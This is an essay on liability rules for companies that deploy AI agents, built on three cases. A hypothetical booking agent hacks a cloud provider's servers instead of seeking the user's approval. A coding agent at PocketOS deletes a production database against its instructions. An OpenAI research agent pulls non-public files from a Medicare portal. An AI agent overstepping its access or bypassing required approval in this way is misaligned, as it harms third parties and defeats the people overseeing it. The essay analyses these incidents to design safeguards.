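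In the booking case, a hypothetical from IMDA, Company Y supplies an AI agent that acts as a personal assistant and can operate a web browser. A customer, Alice, tells it to sign up for a class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a file with her phone number and card details, but cloud provider Z, which stores the file, is unexpectedly down for maintenance. The agent breaks into Z's servers despite Z's standard security measures. The break-in prolongs Z's downtime and makes other customers' documents public, and identity thieves then steal money from some of those customers.

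Alice had told the AI agent to check with her before any sensitive or high-impact step. In its written reasoning, the agent identified the break-in as high-impact but noted that she was asleep and that the class might soon be full. Y's terms of use warned of unexpected actions and made users responsible for them.

Alice is a consumer, so the case has no deployer in the usual sense. The Singapore group briefly considered treating her as a deployer because she set the goal and the limits, but preferred to call her a user. Y is closer to an employer because it assembled the AI agent, chose its tools and decided how approvals would work, so Y has the deployer's duties in the analysis below.

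### A coding agent that deletes a database

PocketOS is a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, it lost its production database, which held the live data its customers relied on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. PocketOS had given a task in a test environment to Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent used a stored access token, a kind of digital key, to send PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, a single command that deleted the database and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours.

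Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that PocketOS had told the AI agent not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. But PocketOS had also let the agent work with access to live systems. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the company had created the token for routine work on web domains and did not know the token could also delete production data. Railway did not ask for confirmation. It also kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data, as its documentation disclosed. The most recent backup that PocketOS could recover by itself was three months old.

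Another Railway customer had lost a database on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee explained that a deletion command sent by software took effect immediately and permanently. Deletions made through Railway's dashboard could be undone within 48 hours. After the PocketOS incident, Railway restored PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to more kinds of deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

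PocketOS was the deployer, Anthropic was the developer, and the company behind Cursor was the system provider. Strictly speaking, the third parties were the people who had booked cars from the rental businesses, since the businesses themselves had contracts with PocketOS.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's own research team was using the agent to study public spending on medicine, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public files from the portal, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes the agent as an internal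 one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

By 12 August, OpenAI had recorded the breach during a review of billions of past test and training runs. It first told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the AI agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

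OpenAI was both developer and deployer, much as Scott Technology was both the builder of the machine that killed Michael Sherry and his employer.

### The four rules and their results

The four rules are simplified versions of the ones that apply to employers:

1. **General duty.** A regulator can fine a deployer that left a hazard in place which it knew about or could have discovered. The deployer can defend itself by proving that it had, taught, monitored and enforced a rule that the AI agent broke.
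2. **Reversed burden.** The deployer pays full damages for harm its AI agent caused, unless it proves that it could not reasonably have done more. (Britain uses this rule for prosecutions, not for damages.)
3. **No-fault payment.** The deployer's insurer pays two-thirds of each proven loss, up to $5,000 per claimant, and nobody can sue the companies behind the AI agent.
4. **Strict liability with recovery.** The deployer pays full damages however careful it was, and can then recover part of the money from other companies in the chain.

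The table uses invented figures to compare the amounts. Suppose that in the booking case 40 customers lose $3,000 each and Z loses $80,000, a total of $200,000. Suppose also that PocketOS's outage costs 20 car rental businesses $6,000 each, or $120,000, and that Services Australia spends $100,000 on investigation and repairs. The table leaves out any contract terms that limit liability and assumes that all these losses can be recovered, although courts often reject claims for purely financial loss.

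| Rule | Booking case: $200,000 | PocketOS: $120,000 | Medicare portal: $100,000 | Precautions rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | Probably no fine; victims receive nothing | PocketOS probably pays a fine; victims receive nothing | OpenAI probably pays a fine; the agency receives nothing | Removing known hazards and enforcing rules |
| Reversed burden | Y pays $200,000 or nothing, depending on what it can prove | PocketOS pays $120,000 | OpenAI probably pays $100,000 | Every reasonable precaution, with records to prove it |
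| No-fault payment | Y's insurer pays $85,000 | PocketOS's insurer pays $80,000 | OpenAI's insurer pays $5,000 | Preventing frequent small losses, if premiums reflect claims |
| Strict liability with recovery | Y pays $200,000 and recovers part of it | PocketOS pays $120,000 and may recover part of it | OpenAI pays $100,000 and has nobody to recover it from | Any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents; using the AI agent less |

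Under the general duty, victims would still have to sue for negligence.

PocketOS would do badly under every rule. It did not know what the token could do, but it could have found out, which is enough to breach the general duty. Its instruction against destructive commands would count as a rule for the misconduct defence, but the AI agent had the access it needed to break it. None of the four rules would compensate PocketOS for its own losses, just as workers' compensation does not pay an employer whose robot wrecks a conveyor. To recover its losses, PocketOS would need insurance or a contract claim against its suppliers.

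The booking case is the closest. Under the general duty, a regulator would have to show that Y knew of the hazard or could have discovered it. The AI agent described the break-in as high-impact in its log, but that may not count as Y's knowledge. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case about trading software that sold cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market rate, most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. Nobody at Y knew of the break-in when Y designed the AI agent. IMDA cautions that *Quoine* involved software that followed fixed rules, so courts might treat AI agents differently.

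If the burden of proof were reversed, Y would have to explain why it relied on the AI agent to ask for permission when it could easily have made other software hold purchases until Alice approved them. A break-in is harder to block because each step may look like ordinary use of a browser. The 40 customers would be compensated in full unless Y proved that it had tested the AI agent thoroughly and that no practical filter would have stopped the break-in, in which case they would receive nothing.

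### Near misses

The Medicare breach did little damage, so OpenAI would owe very little under the two rules that require payment without proof of fault. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Williams, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications "minor" but warned that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. The same AI agent in a hospital's systems might have exposed patients' records, so a company that pays only for actual harm owes less when it is lucky.

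A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, just as OSHA can cite an employer for an open robot cell. The strongest evidence against OpenAI would be that it ran an AI agent on the open internet without the usual safeguards and took almost eight weeks to notice what the agent had done. If OpenAI replied that researchers need to test models without those safeguards, that would be a reason to test them in isolation or watch them more closely.

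Existing law seems to have had little effect. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The Australian government has since accepted a recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that does something harmful, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This resembles a British employer's duty, but the government has not settled the offence's form. It is therefore unclear whether the company would have to prove that its steps were reasonable or the prosecution would have to prove that they were not. As described, the offence would cover OpenAI but not a deployer like PocketOS, which did not develop a model.

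### How sharing the cost can weaken safety

A right to recover money from other companies makes strict liability fairer to deployers, but it can also reduce their reason to prevent accidents. Suppose the break-in in the booking case has a 1% chance of happening in any month and an expected harm of $2,000 a month. Y could prevent it with a $1,500-a-month monitoring service, which would save society more than it costs.

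| Rule | Y's average monthly cost without the service | Does Y buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| No-fault payment, with premiums that fully reflect Y's claims | $850 | No |
| Strict liability, with no recovery | $2,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, with the developer always repaying 40% | $1,200 | No |

Y would also buy the service under a reversed burden, because a court would probably consider it a reasonable precaution and Y would have to pay the full $2,000 without it.

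The problem in the last row of the table comes from fixing the shares in advance. A court could instead divide the loss according to which precautions each company missed. If Y could have prevented the break-in for $1,500 a month and the developer could not have done so at a reasonable cost, Y should bear the whole loss. Y would then buy the service. The court would have to consider fault, but only in the dispute between the companies.

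Responsibility would be harder to divide in the PocketOS case. PocketOS controlled the token and its own backups. Anthropic's training affected how reliably the model followed instructions, and Cursor's maker could have blocked destructive commands. But one of the easiest precautions was probably Railway's to take. It already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through its dashboard, so the same delay was clearly feasible for deletions made by software commands. A fair scheme would therefore let PocketOS recover money from Railway, even though Railway supplied neither the model nor the AI agent.

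There is less reason to make Z share the loss in the booking case than to make Railway share the loss in its case, because Z had taken standard precautions and had no dealings with Y. Railway's customer depended on it, and another customer's loss eleven days earlier had shown the damage the command could do.

### Equivalents of lockout, guards, supervision and training

Singapore's IMDA publishes a governance framework for AI agents. Its liability paper refers companies to technical guidance on using agents safely from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency. The paper also lists what each company in the chain controls and the mistakes it could make. Most items on the list for deployers have a counterpart in a robot cell.

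| Robot cell | AI agent | Incident where it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Lockout | Removing access to live systems and storing the keys where the AI agent cannot reach them | PocketOS |
| Guards | Limits set by other software, such as permission to read but not delete, spending caps and delays | PocketOS |
| Supervision | Human approval for high-risk steps, and monitoring while the AI agent works | Medicare portal |
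| Training records | Results of tests of whether the AI agent follows instructions, and proof that its supervisors know how to oversee it | Booking case |

PocketOS did something like telling a colleague not to restart a machine while leaving the key in the switch, instead of using a lockout. A test environment is safe only if nothing inside it can give access to the live system.

Railway's 48-hour delay would have worked like a good fence around a robot, because it would have applied whether a person or an AI agent sent the command, and whatever the reason. Instructions in a prompt are more like a warning sign, because they depend on the agent following them.

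Supervision is harder to copy. The Singapore group acknowledged that meaningful human approval becomes difficult as AI agents get faster and their work more complex. It discussed varying oversight with risk, so that people review only the exceptions in routine work but must authorise significant actions. Alice's instruction followed this approach but failed because the AI agent decided for itself whether to ask, and it treated her silence as a reason to go ahead. Software separate from the agent should handle the approval step and block the action until someone answers.

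Live monitoring might have caught the Medicare breach within hours. Ax Sharma of the security firm Manifold Security told Coker that if OpenAI could not see what its own AI agent was doing in real time, other companies should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. This is sound advice, but a careless deployer's lawyers can use it to argue that even OpenAI did no better. OSHA law addresses that argument by judging employers against what a diligent employer could have discovered, even if most employers do not look.

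Training records are the hardest of the employer rules to apply to AI agents. A worker with a certificate has learned a rule and will probably still know it next month, but a test of an AI agent shows only how one version behaved in the situations tested. The deployer therefore has to repeat the test when the model, tools or instructions change. The group lists failing to test the system periodically among deployers' mistakes.

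Guidance like this could eventually work like R15.06, the American robot standard, which does not bind employers but can serve as evidence against them.

### Whether an AI agent's disobedience can excuse its deployer

The employee misconduct defence exists because an employer cannot fully control what its employees do. Deployers can make a similar argument, since they cannot retrain the model and an AI agent may get round a restriction.

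The argument is weaker for deployers because they can often make the forbidden act impossible. PocketOS could have given its AI agent a token that did not allow deletions, whereas a factory cannot remove a mechanic's ability to climb a fence. A company that relies on an instruction when it could have withheld access has not shown that the breach was unpreventable.

An AI agent's disobedience is also more predictable than a human worker's in one respect. The judge in *Riverdale* excused the employer partly because one man's decision to push the wire mesh with his foot was idiosyncratic. Thousands of deployers may be using the same AI model, and it may break the same rule for many of them. After the news reported the PocketOS incident, other companies that gave coding agents similar access could hardly call a deletion unforeseeable.

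A narrow version of the defence would still make sense. The deployer would have to prove that software limits backed up the rule, that tests showed the AI agent following it, that someone monitored the work, and that it withdrew the agent's access after any earlier breach. If the agent then got past the limits because of a flaw that nobody could reasonably have found, a fine would achieve little.

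That should excuse the deployer only from the fine. A worker who helps cause his own injury by disobeying a rule usually still receives workers' compensation. The customers in the booking case did nothing wrong, so it would be odd to protect them less than a careless robot operator.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the law to discourage AI agents from disobeying by giving them something to lose. They propose "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AI agents would run. Each would hold money and computing power in its own name and could be sued. They argue that because AI agents need these resources to achieve their goals, those running a corporation would avoid harmful acts that led to damages. The human owners could still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

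If this worked, an AI agent's disobedience would be more like a worker's, and the case for excusing a careful owner would be stronger. But it requires AI agents that have stable goals and respond to the threat of losing money. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to produce such agents, because badly run corporations would go bankrupt. Strangers could suffer a lot of harm in the meantime, and a bankrupt corporation could not compensate them.

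### Incident reports and an agreed standard

No rule can make a deployer pay if nobody knows its AI agent was involved. The customers in the booking case would notice that their money had been stolen, but they might not find out about the leak or who caused it. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must first be able to tie each action by an AI agent to a human or a company. This is difficult when one AI agent calls on several others that run on different companies' models.

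Incident reports would help victims and insurers. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting within a set time, including for "misaligned behaviour". The government accepted this, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting, liability and redress among the gaps in regulation.

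Liability can discourage reporting. If a report can lead to a damages claim, a company has a reason to look less hard for incidents or describe them vaguely, much as some employers suppress injury claims. According to Bot Mutiny, the Australian review suggested protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses. That should produce more reports, but they would lose much of their value if the protection stopped victims from using them as evidence. One compromise would be to protect reports of near misses, which have no victims, and require companies to tell anyone who was harmed.

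The general duty and the reversed burden also need an agreed standard of care. The Singapore group generally thought that a company with insufficient safeguards would be liable, but found it difficult to say what level of safeguards would be reasonable. A standard is easier to write for a narrow task. An inspector can check a rule such as "Keep keys to live data away from coding agents", but a general-purpose assistant can go wrong in too many ways to list. Under strict liability or no-fault payment, a victim can claim without such a standard, although companies that want to divide the loss by fault would still need one.

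### Caps and insurance

The kind of cap on claims determines who loses out. Under the no-fault rule, which limits each claimant to $5,000, each identity theft victim in the booking case receives $2,000 of their $3,000, while Z receives $5,000 of its $80,000. This limit suits a scheme meant mainly for individuals. The Singapore group also discussed limiting liability by proximity, for example to people one or two steps from the incident. A one-step limit might cover Z, whose servers the AI agent attacked, but exclude the customers whose data leaked as a result. Those customers are least able to protect themselves, so a one-step limit would be a poor choice.

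A limit per claimant also does little about the risk that most worries insurers, a flaw in one model that affects many deployers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like Y, and each month there is a 1% chance that such a flaw causes the booking incident at all of them. Without limits, the insurer's average cost is $2 million a month and its worst month costs $200 million. The no-fault limits reduce these figures to $850,000 and $85 million, but the worst month still costs 100 times the average. Only a limit on the insurer's total payout, or a government promise to cover losses above a certain level, would change that ratio.

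The insurance market in 2026 was not ready for a compulsory scheme. More policies were excluding AI, start-ups such as Harbor were too small to support such a scheme, and insurers lacked claims records for AI agents like those they use to set employers' premiums.

Even without insurance, OpenAI could pay for a breach like the one in Australia. A start-up like PocketOS could go bankrupt if its insurance excluded the harm, and its customers would then have a valid claim against a company with no money. Strict liability therefore does little for the victims of small deployers unless the deployer is insured or the victim can claim directly from a larger company in the chain.

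No-fault payment depends on insurance even more, because victims give up the right to sue in return for reliable benefits. If a legislature required insurance while insurers were still withdrawing coverage, the insurers would in effect decide which businesses could use AI agents. Public funds like Ohio's partly solve this problem in workers' compensation. A similar fund for AI agents could cover deployers that private insurers refuse. Without claims data, the fund might at first charge careful deployers too much and careless ones too little, but the data it collected would help insurers set prices later.
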